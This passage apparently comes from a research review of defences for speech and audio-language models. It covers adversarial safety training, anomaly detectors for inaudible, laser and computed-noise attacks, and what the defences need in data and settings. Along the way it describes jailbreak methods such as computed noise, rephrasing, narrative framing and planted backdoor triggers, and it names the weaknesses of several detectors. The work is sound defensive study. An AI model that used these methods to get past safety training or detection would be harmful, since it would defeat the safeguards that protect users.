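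On the 18 unfamiliar image attacks, the method improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was only about 1% in a text classification test, and results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Ten years earlier, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had shown that the approach can fail when networks learn to make their internal numbers very large, as some did, so that a disturbance of fixed size no longer matters.

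Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in audio in *Rebellion*. They trained Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 harmless ones, with the questions read by a speech synthesiser. The harmful questions contained no jailbreaks. At each training step, they estimated the internal disturbance that would most weaken the model's safe answers, then trained the model to give those answers despite it. They also trained a comparison model on the same data without the disturbances.

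Both models refused all the plain harmful questions in the test. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers to attacks that were not in the training data.

| Attack | Standard training | With internal disturbances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rephrased requests | 50.6% | 0% |
| Requests with 3 seconds of computed noise | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Requests with 12 seconds of computed noise | 90.0% | 32.5% |

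The improvement did not reduce the model's scores on mathematics and biology questions. Huang and colleagues computed the noise separately for each model, with full access to its weights, so the defended model faced attacks designed for it. With the longest noise, 65% of the defended model's answers began with "Sure", but many then cited safety rules and refused.

This is the best audio evidence that attack data defenders make themselves can protect against attacks they did not make, but it comes from one model and two kinds of attack. The noise results are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests the test used only about 80 requests. The protection also weakened considerably as the noise got longer.

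The method also depends on choosing the right strength of disturbance. When Huang and colleagues made the disturbance ten times stronger, the success rate of the shorter noise attack rose from 1.3% to 28.8%, and the biology score dropped from 46% to 39%. At a tenth of the original strength, rephrased requests succeeded 13% of the time. Casper and colleagues similarly had difficulty choosing a layer, and compared layers partly by how robust the resulting models were. The training needs no examples of attacks, but a defender would probably need some to choose these settings well.

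## The view that a detector needs only normal audio

Anomaly detection may allow a learned defence to work without examples of the attacks it is supposed to stop. Normal audio is much easier to get than attacks, and if it is enough to build a detector, a company could protect a voice assistant before anyone has attacked it. The detector might even catch an attack nobody had thought of.

### How a detector learns what is normal

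Building such a detector takes four steps:

1. Collect normal audio, either by recording ordinary users or by taking clips from a public collection of speech.
2. Learn a model of it. Software turns each clip into features, such as the energy in different frequency bands, and the model records which values are usual and how they vary together.
3. Score new clips by their distance from the model.
4. Set a threshold, using normal clips that played no part in step 2, and flag anything that scores above it.

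With a single feature, the distance can simply be the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* contains the features of the new clip, μ contains their averages over normal clips, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how closely it follows the others. Suppose the energies in two neighbouring frequency bands usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A clip in which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, the distance is 8.9, because that combination is much rarer even though each value is equally unusual by itself.

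The distance can also be the error in rebuilding a clip from normal parts, or the disagreement between two transcripts.

In *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, a survey of such methods, Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why the idea is hard to apply. The boundary between normal and abnormal is difficult to draw in the complex feature spaces of neural networks, and attackers can make their inputs resemble normal data. The survey also distinguishes unintentional anomalies from inputs designed to cause an error. A distance score can't separate these two kinds, because a crying baby may be further from clean speech than a faint hiss that an attacker computed.

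### Setting a threshold from normal audio

Suppose a developer wants a false alarm rate of 1% and has kept 1,000 normal clips out of training. The developer scores them all and sorts them from highest to lowest. These scores are invented:

| Rank among the 1,000 normal clips | Score |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 11 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 2.0 |

Ten clips, or 1%, score above a threshold of 6.2. The detector will flag a new clip that scores 7.4 and pass one that scores 5.0.

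With only ten clips above the threshold, the true false alarm rate for new clips of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the developer had only 100 clips and left one above the threshold, the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 5%. The developer also has to set the threshold using clips the model wasn't trained on. A model usually fits its training clips better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training clips would probably be too low and cause too many alarms. Even a careful threshold only works for audio like the clips used to set it. If those clips were recorded in quiet studies, the false alarm rate may be much higher in kitchens.

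Finding out how many attacks the detector will catch requires examples of attacks as well as normal audio. A threshold of 6.2 will catch nearly all attacks if they typically score 20, but it will miss most of them if they typically score 3.

### Signals that enter through the microphone's electronics

Some of the strongest results for this approach come from detecting commands sent to a microphone by ultrasound, laser or electromagnetic interference. Microphone circuits are designed for audible sound, so other signals tend to leave distortions in the recording.

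Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Normality is Enough*, built NormDetect, a detector for inaudible voice commands. These attacks look different on different devices, but the team found that normal recordings share similar patterns across time and frequency. NormDetect compresses a clip's spectrum into a smaller set of numbers, finds the closest matches among standard pieces learned from normal audio, and rebuilds the spectrum from those pieces. It reproduces normal clips almost exactly but makes larger errors on attacks, because none of the learned pieces fit them. On 383,320 test samples from 24 smart devices, NormDetect had an average AUC of 0.995 and an equal error rate of 2.23%.

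MicGuard, which Liu and colleagues presented a year later, also covers lasers and electromagnetic signals. Its first check looks for the carrier, the high-frequency wave that transports the hidden command. A device that takes 48,000 samples a second can't represent a 32,000-hertz carrier correctly, so any of it that gets past the microphone's filter appears at 16,000 hertz (48,000 minus 32,000) as a straight line through the whole recording. MicGuard immediately rejects clips with such a line. Electromagnetic attacks and some laser attacks leave no line, so the remaining clips go through a second check.

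The second check measures disorder in the spectrum. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary recordings, a standard measure of disorder averaged 0.08 for normal audio and 0.36 to 0.61 for the three kinds of attack. MicGuard divides the spectrum into small patches, calculates the disorder in each, and uses a neural network to turn the resulting map into features. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance between these features and those it has stored from normal speech.

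The normal speech consisted of 2,438 clips from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English speech, and none came from the devices under test. The test set had 333,655 attack samples and 31,844 genuine ones, recorded on 16 phones, tablets, recorders and microphone sensors. The average AUC was 0.988. In a comparison of designs, the full system missed 0.6% of attacks and flagged 0.9% of genuine clips. Loud background speech, at 70 decibels, lowered the average AUC to 0.959, partly because noise in genuine recordings resembles the disorder the system is designed to detect.

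MicGuard was trained without attacks, but Liu and colleagues needed them to choose its features. They carried out attacks, compared the recordings with normal ones, and chose among three measures of disorder by how well each separated the two. The choice of features greatly affected accuracy. When they replaced the map of disorder with an ordinary spectrum, the detector missed 23% of attacks and flagged 32% of genuine clips.

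That is still a much smaller requirement than a training set of attacks, and researchers can meet it in a laboratory before any criminal tries the method. The features also have a physical basis. An attacker can choose the command's words and the signal's strength, but can't redesign the victim's microphone. The AUC stayed above 0.97 for every device at every power level. Liu and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knew the system would leave disorder in the recording, although they didn't test such an attacker.

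Barriers can block ultrasound that travels through the air, but *SUAD* (2025) describes an attack that sends ultrasound through solid surfaces and a defence against it. A detector like MicGuard might still catch this attack if the distortion arises mainly in the microphone, but only a test could confirm that. Liu and colleagues also exclude ordinary audible sound from MicGuard's scope, so a recording of the owner's voice could get past it.

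### Comparing transcripts from several recognisers

A computed waveform attack may leave no trace in the microphone, but it often works on only one recogniser. The detector in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) relies on this weakness. It sends each clip to the protected recogniser and at least one other, and flags the clip if the transcripts differ too much.

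In one example, a person says "I wish you wouldn't", and an attacker has altered the recording so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech outputs "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers both returned the original sentence. Even the next version of DeepSpeech, which has the same architecture, returned "I wish you live".

Speech recognisers that are not under attack also produce different transcripts of the same audio, often by choosing different words that sound alike. The detector therefore converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, then scores the similarity of the codes from 0 (very different) to 1 (the same).

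Zeng and colleagues set thresholds on 2,400 normal clips from LibriSpeech, aiming for a false alarm rate below 5%. They then tested the detector on 2,400 attacks against DeepSpeech, 1,800 computed with full access to the model and 600 without.

| Second recogniser | Flag if similarity is below | False alarm rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next version of DeepSpeech | 0.88 | 4.13% | 100% |
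| Google | 0.82 | 4.75% | 99.83% |
| Amazon | 0.85 | 3.92% | 99.92% |

The false alarm rates come from the same clips used to set the thresholds, so they could be somewhat higher on new clips. The detection rates don't have this problem, because the thresholds were set without any attacks.

The paper's headline accuracy of 99.88% comes from a classifier that compared four recognisers and had attack examples in its training data. Classifiers with one extra recogniser and attack examples had false alarm rates of 0.25% to 1.71% and caught at least 99.5% of attacks. The attack examples mainly showed how far the threshold could move before the detector began to miss attacks. They didn't change the similarity scores. Without attack examples, a developer can choose a strict threshold to reduce false alarms, but won't know how many attacks it lets through.

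The method needs a good second recogniser. When Zeng and colleagues used a weaker one, overall accuracy fell below 80%. Noise can also cause false alarms. They took 118 normal clips and added noise with four times the power of the speech. People could still understand the clips, but the recogniser mostly got them wrong. They counted these clips as attacks and reported that the detector flagged more than 90% of them. But clips like these could come from honest users next to a busy road, and flagging those would be a mistake.

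An attack can escape detection if the hidden command is close to what the speaker said, or if it fools all the recognisers. In 2018 nobody had a systematic way to fool several recognisers at once, so Zeng and colleagues simulated the similarity scores such attacks would produce, without making any audio. They gave each imaginary attack a high score for the recognisers it was supposed to fool and a low one for the rest. A detector trained on real attacks caught only 30% to 65% of the imaginary attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers. After training on imaginary attacks, a detector classified 97% of test cases correctly.

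This preparation was sensible, because later attacks have transferred better between models. It also shows that a defender can use normal audio to build the basic detector and invented attacks to find its weak points. The reported detection rates above 99% are for recognisers and attacks from 2018, and a modern attack may fool more than one recogniser.

### Checking whether the output survives mild distortion

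A computed attack usually depends on fine details of the waveform, so a small distortion may break it while leaving normal speech understandable. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each clip before and after such a distortion and flags the clip if the transcripts differ too much.

WaveGuard measures the difference between two transcripts by counting the letters and spaces it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. "Open the door" and "open a door" differ by three edits in 13 characters, or 0.23. In one tested attack, DeepSpeech heard "browse to evil dot com". After WaveGuard reduced the precision of the waveform, the transcript became "i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about", which is nearly what the speaker had said.

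Hussain and colleagues tried five distortions:

- lowering the sampling rate and restoring it
- storing each sample with less precision
- reducing the highest and lowest frequencies
- converting the sound into a mel spectrogram, a summary based on human hearing, and rebuilding the waveform from it
- rebuilding the speech from a simple model of the human vocal tract

The distortion has to be strong enough to disrupt the attack but not so strong that the recogniser misunderstands normal speech.

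The tests used 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, and an attacked version of each clip for every kind of attack. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

| Attack | AUC across the five distortions |
|---|---:|
| Chosen phrase, on DeepSpeech | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Chosen phrase, with changes that people can't hear | 1.00 |
| Chosen phrase, designed to survive room acoustics | 0.93 to 1.00 |
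| One noise that garbles any speech | 0.91 to 0.97 |

The last attack was the hardest to detect. It is designed only to make the transcript wrong, so the transcript changes less when the distortion weakens the attack.

WaveGuard's score needs no attack examples, and a developer could set its threshold from normal clips alone. But Hussain and colleagues used one of the attacks to adjust the strength of most of the distortions, and they used 50 attacked and normal clips to pick the thresholds behind their accuracy figures. The AUC is therefore a better guide than accuracy to what the score can do. Hussain and colleagues also reported very high detection rates with no false alarms for two of the attacks, but a test on 100 normal clips can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

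Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, applied the idea to speaker recognition and trained only on normal audio. Their system makes several distorted copies of a clip and records how much the speaker recogniser's score changes for each. A one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around normal examples, then decides whether the changes are unusual. They trained the classifier on 700 normal trials and tested the system against attacks computed with five methods.

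For speaker verification, FraudWhistler detected 87.8% of attacks. Some of the attacks it missed failed to fool the verifier, so the whole system stopped 97.6%. In the same test, WaveGuard detected 80.6%. Both detection rates are well below WaveGuard's near-perfect scores on speech recognition, although the task and attacks were different. Adding FraudWhistler also reduced the share of normal clips that the verifier handled correctly from 99.7% to 94.3%. At those rates, a bank with a million genuine calls would have more than 50,000 extra failures.

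The developers also relied on attacks before training began. They compared 15 distortions by how well each separated attacked clips from normal ones and how long each took, then chose six.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these systems, addresses hidden triggers that attackers plant by tampering with a model's training data. It combines two kinds of test. Mild distortions keep the speech intelligible, so the model's answer to a normal clip should stay the same. Severe distortions mix in other audio and destroy the meaning, so the answer to a normal clip should usually change. A trigger can disturb either pattern. Some triggers are so strong that the model still gives the attacker's answer when the speech is ruined, while others stop working after a slight distortion.

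STEP learns both patterns from normal clips and needs only the model's final answer. Across seven attacks, its average AUC was 0.979 and its equal error rate was 4.54%. Because it uses both tests, it doesn't rely on the mistaken assumption that all triggers are robust, which weakened earlier detectors on audio. The main experiments used tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as recognising a speaker or a short command. A large audio-language model can express the same answer in many ways, so a change in wording would be a poor sign of an attack.

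### Looking for unusual activity inside the network

A detector can also examine how a recogniser processes the sound. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) search the recogniser's activations for groups of units that are unusually active together.

The detector first runs normal clips through the recogniser and stores the activation of every unit in one layer. For a new clip, it calculates each unit's p-value, which is the share of normal clips in which that unit was at least as active. It adds one to both the number of such clips and the total, so the p-value is never zero. A p-value of 0.02 means that the unit was at least this active in about 2% of normal clips.

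One unusual unit means little in a layer with thousands, because some will be unusual by chance. The method therefore looks for the group that gives the strongest evidence. There are far too many possible groups to check, but a mathematical shortcut makes this unnecessary. The best group always consists of the units with the lowest p-values, so the software sorts them and only has to decide how many to include. With the settings that Akinwande and colleagues used, the score comes to:

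$$F=\max_{k}\; k\,\ln\frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

Here *k* is the number of units in the group and $p_{(k)}$ is the highest p-value among them. In a layer of 1,000 units, the p-values for a typical normal clip are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 200 units have p-values below 0.2. That group scores 200 × ln 5, or about 322, and the highest-scoring group of any size scores about 368. If an attack pushes the p-values of 500 units below 0.2, the score rises to at least 805.

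Akinwande and colleagues tested four layers in each of three experiments, with two attacks. Each experiment used 100 or 200 normal clips and 90 or 100 attacked ones.

| Recogniser and speech | Normal clips for comparison | AUC, best layer | AUC, other layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 800 | 0.973 | 0.158 to 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 800 | 0.982 | 0.038 to 0.568 |
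| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 300 | 0.755 | 0.479 to 0.571 |

The best layer did well for DeepSpeech but only moderately for Google's Lingvo. Most other layers were close to chance or worse. An AUC of 0.038 means that attacked clips nearly always scored lower than normal ones, so their activations were less unusual by this measure. A defender could reverse the rule for that layer and get an AUC of 0.962, but would need examples of attacks to know to reverse it.

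Choosing the layer raises the same problem. The method needs no attacks to calculate a score, but only tests on attacks showed that the layer behind the 0.973 and 0.982 figures was better than the others. The same layer was best in both DeepSpeech experiments, so a defender might be able to choose it using one known attack and keep it for others, but it is less clear how to choose a layer for a new model.

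*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a later paper, reports that attacked audio changes the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the answer. The balance of attention between the audio and the user's context shifted consistently enough to help separate attacked clips from normal ones. This also supports the idea that attacks leave traces inside the network, but comparing attacked and normal clips is easier than recognising an attack after seeing only normal clips.

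### Requests that sound normal

All these methods look for physical or computational side effects of an attack. A persuasive request in an ordinary voice may have none.

Suppose a child who wants to know about a surprise party asks the assistant for a story about a family just like this one. The microphone receives ordinary sound. Several speech recognisers would produce much the same transcript, even after mild distortion, because the child really said those words. The audio system processes the sound correctly, and the attack succeeds because of how the assistant then responds to the request.

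Feng and colleagues found that this kind of narrative framing was effective and quick to use. Looking for unusual wording instead of unusual sound might not catch it, because asking for a story is one of the most normal things a child can do with a voice assistant. Many harmless requests would look stranger, so a detector that learned the usual topics might flag a question about repairing a harpsichord and miss the one about Saturday.

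An attacker who changes how a request is spoken also changes the audio, but honest users' voices vary in the same ways. Adding more of those voices to the normal data would reduce false alarms, but it would also train the detector to accept the same voices from an attacker.

Activations might still reveal a disguised harmful request if the model processes it differently from a harmless one. Akinwande and colleagues didn't test this, since all their attacks altered the waveform. The difference would also have to reflect the request's purpose, and recordings of normal speech contain no information about which requests a model should refuse.

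## How much attack data adversarial training has needed

Adversarial training can teach a model which requests to refuse. The most direct evidence on how much data this takes in audio comes from Alexos and colleagues, who used four hours of harmful speech, none of it from a real attack, to make two speech-enabled language models much harder to jailbreak.

### Four hours of harmful speech

Both models had the same speech encoder, which fed its output to a language model with 800 million parameters in one and 3 billion in the other. The team first trained both models to transcribe 960 hours of English speech. It then trained them to answer spoken questions, using 160,000 harmless clips (150 hours) from a speech synthesiser.

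The written requests and refusals for the harmful speech came from four existing collections. Synthesisers read each request in 2 to 26 voices, producing 6,600 clips that averaged about two seconds. Because each request appears in several voices, the clips probably contain between about 250 and 3,300 different requests.

Adversarial training then ran for 100 epochs (passes through a dataset), alternating between adversarial and regular epochs. In an adversarial epoch, the software altered each harmful clip to draw out an answer such as "Sure, I can help you with that" and trained the model to refuse the altered clip. In a regular epoch, it trained the model to give helpful answers to unaltered, harmless questions. The search for each alteration took 30 steps for the smaller model and 50 for the larger. The changes were barely perceptible, with less than a hundred-thousandth of the speech's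 power.

For comparison, the team gave the same models ordinary safety training on the unaltered harmful clips. They then attacked every model with full access to its weights. The table shows the safety rate, the share of answers that a judging language model rated safe, under the strongest attack. The remaining share is the attack success rate.

| Model | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Adversarial training |
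|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller | 4.5% | 7.6% | 33.3% |
| Larger | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

The figures for adversarial training are the best of three versions of each model, which differed in how much harmless speech they had.

Without attacks, ordinary safety training was nearly sufficient, giving the larger model a safety rate of 97%, compared with 100% after adversarial training. The gap widened as the attacks got stronger. But the attacks that still worked after adversarial training were only slightly harder to find, taking an average of 19 search steps instead of 17.

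### What 66 test clips can show

The test used only 66 clips, so 71.2% means 47 safe answers. One standard formula for a 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p$ = 47/66, *n* = 66 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is 0.700 ± 0.107, or about 59% to 81%. The interval for ordinary safety training, with 32 safe answers, is 37% to 60%. The observed improvement of 23 percentage points is probably real, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 38 points. Four hours of harmful speech may therefore have added a lot of protection or only a little.

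The judge adds more uncertainty. When Alexos and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 100 answers, it caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it missed the same share in the main test and never flagged a safe answer as unsafe, the larger model's true safety rates would be about 56% after adversarial training and 21% after ordinary training. Both rates would be lower than reported, but the gap between them would be wider.

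That correction can't be right for every model, though, because the judge flagged 88% of the larger model's answers before any safety training. A judge that catches 65% of unsafe answers can't flag that many unless it also flags safe ones. The true rates are probably lower than the published ones, but it is hard to know by how much.

The test attacks also used the same search method as the training attacks, so the results don't show whether the training would help against attacks that use a persuasive story or an unusual accent.

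### The harmless speech mattered too

Alexos and colleagues varied the amount of harmless speech and kept the four hours of harmful speech fixed. These are the safety rates under the strongest attack:

| Harmless speech | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25,000 clips (25 hours) | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| 50,000 clips (50 hours) | 33.3% | 60.6% |
| 160,000 clips (150 hours) | 19.7% | 71.2% |

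When trained with the smallest amount of harmless speech, the larger model did much worse than it had after ordinary safety training. The same attack data can therefore give good protection or very little, depending on the rest of the training.

Either the greater variety of harmless speech or the extra training could explain the gain. Each regular epoch covered the whole harmless set, so using the largest set also meant more than six times as much training on harmless speech as using the smallest. Alexos and colleagues suggest that too much harmless data made the smaller model overfit, but its results differ by at most nine clips out of 66, which could be chance.

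Training on four hours of harmful speech helped, but the experiments tested no other amount, so nobody knows whether four hours is close to the minimum. One hour might have worked equally well, or 40 hours might have worked far better.

Feng and colleagues write that defences of this kind need "costly finetuning and large-scale data". That fairly describes the computation and the harmless speech in this experiment, but the harmful speech amounts to a few hours at most.

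### Seed data and generated examples

The software computed new alterations to the same four hours of audio in every adversarial epoch, so the model trained on far more than four hours of attacked audio. If half of the 100 epochs were adversarial, the 6,600 clips became about 330,000 attacked clips, or 200 hours. At 50 search steps per clip, the larger model needed 16.5 million steps, each of which involved running the model and calculating how its output would respond to changes in the sound.

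These 330,000 clips still repeat the same requests in the same voices. To add variety, a defender has to write more requests or record them in more voices.

Training on more attacked recordings may not help much. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez and colleagues doubled the length of standard adversarial training from four epochs to eight, which doubled the number of attacked recordings. The word error rate on attacked Polish speech fell from 44.0% to 41.5% for one recogniser and from 33.7% to 31.4% for another. Changing the training attack helped far more. When they computed the attacks on the public model that the attacker would use, four epochs brought the rates down to 22.4% and 24.0%.

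Speech researchers were generating such examples before audio jailbreaks were a concern. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, computed them from the current model during training. They wanted difficult training examples that would help recognisers cope with noise and different recording channels, and had no attacker in mind. Combined with a second technique, in which one model learns from another's outputs, the method reduced word errors by 23% on one benchmark.

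The seed data in recent audio defences are of similar size, although the studies count different things:

| Defence | Seed data | What the software generated |
|---|---|---|
| Alexos and colleagues | 6,600 harmful clips (4 hours) | New waveform changes in each adversarial epoch |
| Lu and colleagues | 3,000 written samples, 2,000 of them harmful | A synthetic embedding for each sample |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,000 safety examples, read aloud | Internal disturbances at each training step |
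| Nafez and colleagues | 2.3 to 30 hours of ordinary speech per language | Attacked copies of the recordings |

None of these needed recordings of real attacks, and neither did *AEGIS*, which used published jailbreak benchmarks totaling 3,800 samples. Lu and colleagues started from text partly because matching sets of instructions, audio and responses are expensive to build, and developers would have to rebuild them for every new kind of input.

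### Experiments that changed the amount of attack data

The clearest test of how much attack data is enough comes from text. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that process each piece of text with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Their method finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often and trains them to refuse. It then trains the router, the part of the model that chooses experts, to treat a jailbreak like the plain version of the same request.

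They repeated the training with smaller fractions of their jailbreak samples. In most settings, 25% to 50% of the samples gave about the same safety as the full set, without a consistent rise in over-refusal. Results fluctuated more for some attacks, such as those that rewrite a request persuasively. These are fractions of one team's collection, so they can't be converted into hours of speech. Other kinds of training might also need more data, because this method changes only 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. Still, the results suggest that adding attack data may stop helping much quite early.

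Leaving out a kind of attack did much more damage. The table shows the share of harmless answers from Qwen3, one of the models, after training on different attacks.

| Training attacks | Tested on altered characters | Tested on nested stories | Tested on persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Altered characters | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Nested stories | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
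| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

New requests caused fewer problems for trained models than new attack methods did. Liang and colleagues trained another model, OLMoE, on one attack at a time and tested it on a separate collection of harmful requests. It gave harmless answers 96% to 100% of the time against the same attack, but only 18% to 55% of the time against a different one. A defender with limited resources should therefore probably reduce the number of requests in the training data before the number of attack methods. However, training on all three methods raised Qwen3's over-refusal rate from 5% to 24%.

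*Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018), an early audio study, also varied the amount of attack data. It used a model that classifies the emotion in speech as positive or negative. The attack added noise from a café, a meeting or a station at a level similar to the background noise already in the recording. As the share of attacked clips in the training data rose from 10% to 100%, the model's error rate fell significantly.

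This is weak evidence about modern attacks, because the noise was not computed to fool the model and so was more like a bad recording than a waveform attack.

*TransferBreaker* comes closer to a useful comparison, because Nafez and colleagues trained the same recogniser, Whisper Medium, on very different amounts of speech. The table shows word error rates on attacked recordings.

| Language | Training speech | Ordinary fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
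|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish | about 30 hours | 86.7% | 24.2% |
| Portuguese | about 30 hours | 83.6% | 21.7% |
| Arabic | about 30 hours | 110.0% | 36.5% |
| Finnish | 2.5 hours | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| Vietnamese | 2.3 hours | 94.3% | 34.6% |

Finnish and Vietnamese had less than a tenth as much data as the other three languages but gained about as much protection. The error rate on normal recordings rose by 1.8 points for Finnish and 1.4 for Vietnamese, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 points for the others.

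The comparison isn't controlled, because languages differ in difficulty and Nafez and colleagues used standard methods to expand the two small sets fourfold. A fairer test would cut the Polish set from 30 hours to 2.5 and change nothing else. The recogniser had also learned from a great deal of speech before this training began, so the result doesn't mean that two hours of audio is enough to build a robust recogniser from scratch.

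The protection also depends on what the attacker knows. The 24.2% for Polish applies to an attacker who has only the public model. The rate was 44.1% when the attacker knew the defence and trained a stand-in model on other speech, 48.6% when the stand-in was trained on the same data as the real model, and 57.5% when the attacker had full access.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Mathematical work suggests that resisting attacks takes more data than ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, which follow a fixed pattern in one class and its exact opposite in the other, with random noise added to every number. A learner has to work out the pattern from examples.

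As an invented example, suppose each list has 10,000 numbers, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single example is mostly noise, but a learner that uses it as its guess at the pattern will still classify more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly. The errors in the guess are random, so they largely cancel out over 10,000 numbers.

An attacker can make them add up instead. Shifting each number by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, in whichever direction hurts most makes this classifier no better than guessing. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in its guess shrinks to a fifth, and the same attack almost never works.

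Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They then showed that the number of examples *n* needed to resist shifts of size ε satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where *c* and *c′* are constants, and ε is neither extremely small nor above a quarter. The lower limit applies to every possible learning method, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid it.

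One second of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives *d* = 16,000, which has a square root of about 126. A clip four times as long doubles that root. But speech is far more structured than two patterns in random noise, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many hours to record.

The requirement also depends on the kind of data. If every number in the data is either +1 or −1, a learner can round away small changes, and one example is again enough. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, uses the term "sample complexity gap" for the difference between how many examples a model needs to be accurate on normal data and on attacked data. Schmidt and colleagues found signs of this gap in photographs of house numbers, where accuracy on normal images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked ones.

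The examples in this theory are normal inputs with correct labels. If the theory carries over to speech, a defender may need more transcribed recordings rather than more real attacks.

### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Later work found that most of the extra examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used three steps:

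1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large unlabelled collection.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

The ordinary model is easy to attack but accurate on normal inputs, so most of the labels it assigns are right. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the same two-class problem, the procedure gives high accuracy under attack with only as many labels as ordinary learning needs, if there is enough unlabelled data.

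Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to 50,000 labelled small colour photographs raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on normal images also rose. For photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 extra images with their labels removed raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

Two other papers from 2019 support this. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* proves that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning in a similar two-class problem.

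The unlabelled data have to be relevant. In Carmon and colleagues' analysis, if half the collection is irrelevant, twice as many relevant examples are needed, so the whole collection has to be four times as large.

A speech recogniser seems well suited to this method, because untranscribed speech is plentiful and the recogniser can transcribe it. The method would help less against jailbreaks, because ordinary recordings contain few harmful requests and a defender would still have to write or collect some.

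The method also doesn't explain why harmless speech helped Alexos and colleagues' larger model. Carmon and colleagues computed attacks on the unlabelled images too, but Alexos and colleagues never attacked the harmless clips during training.

### Normal data without attacked copies

Adding normal data does little to protect against attacks if training never includes attacked versions of it. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for ordinary training, the network classified 96.4% of normal images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

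Nafez and colleagues found much the same in speech. They fine-tuned two recognisers in the ordinary way on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary recordings. Accuracy on normal speech improved steadily, but the word error rate on attacked speech fell by only four or five percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%. With TransferBreaker, about 30 hours of a different Polish collection had been enough to lower the rate to about 24%.

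TransferBreaker's protection therefore does depend on attack data, although the company can make all of it from its own recordings.

Random changes to normal speech are easier to produce than attack examples, but training on them gives a smaller benefit. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested speech recognisers trained with added noise or speed changes against attacks that had full access to each model. Most became somewhat harder to attack: attacks succeeded slightly less often, caused more transcription errors or needed more audible noise. Two common designs, wav2vec and transformer models, improved only a little. The study recommends routinely adding noise during training, since it never made a model much easier to attack. In an older experiment by Latif and colleagues, training with random noise reduced errors under attack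 by 3 to 11 points, but training on the attack itself worked better.

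## How detectors built on a few known attacks do on unfamiliar ones

A detector trained on a few kinds of attack can be nearly perfect on those and still miss a new kind. To check for this, testers leave one kind of attack out of the training data and measure the detection rate on that kind alone.

### Leaving an attack out

Suppose a defender has 1,000 attack clips, 200 of each of five kinds. The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle the clips, train it on 800 and test it on the other 200. The detector will already have been trained on about 160 clips of the same kind as each test clip.

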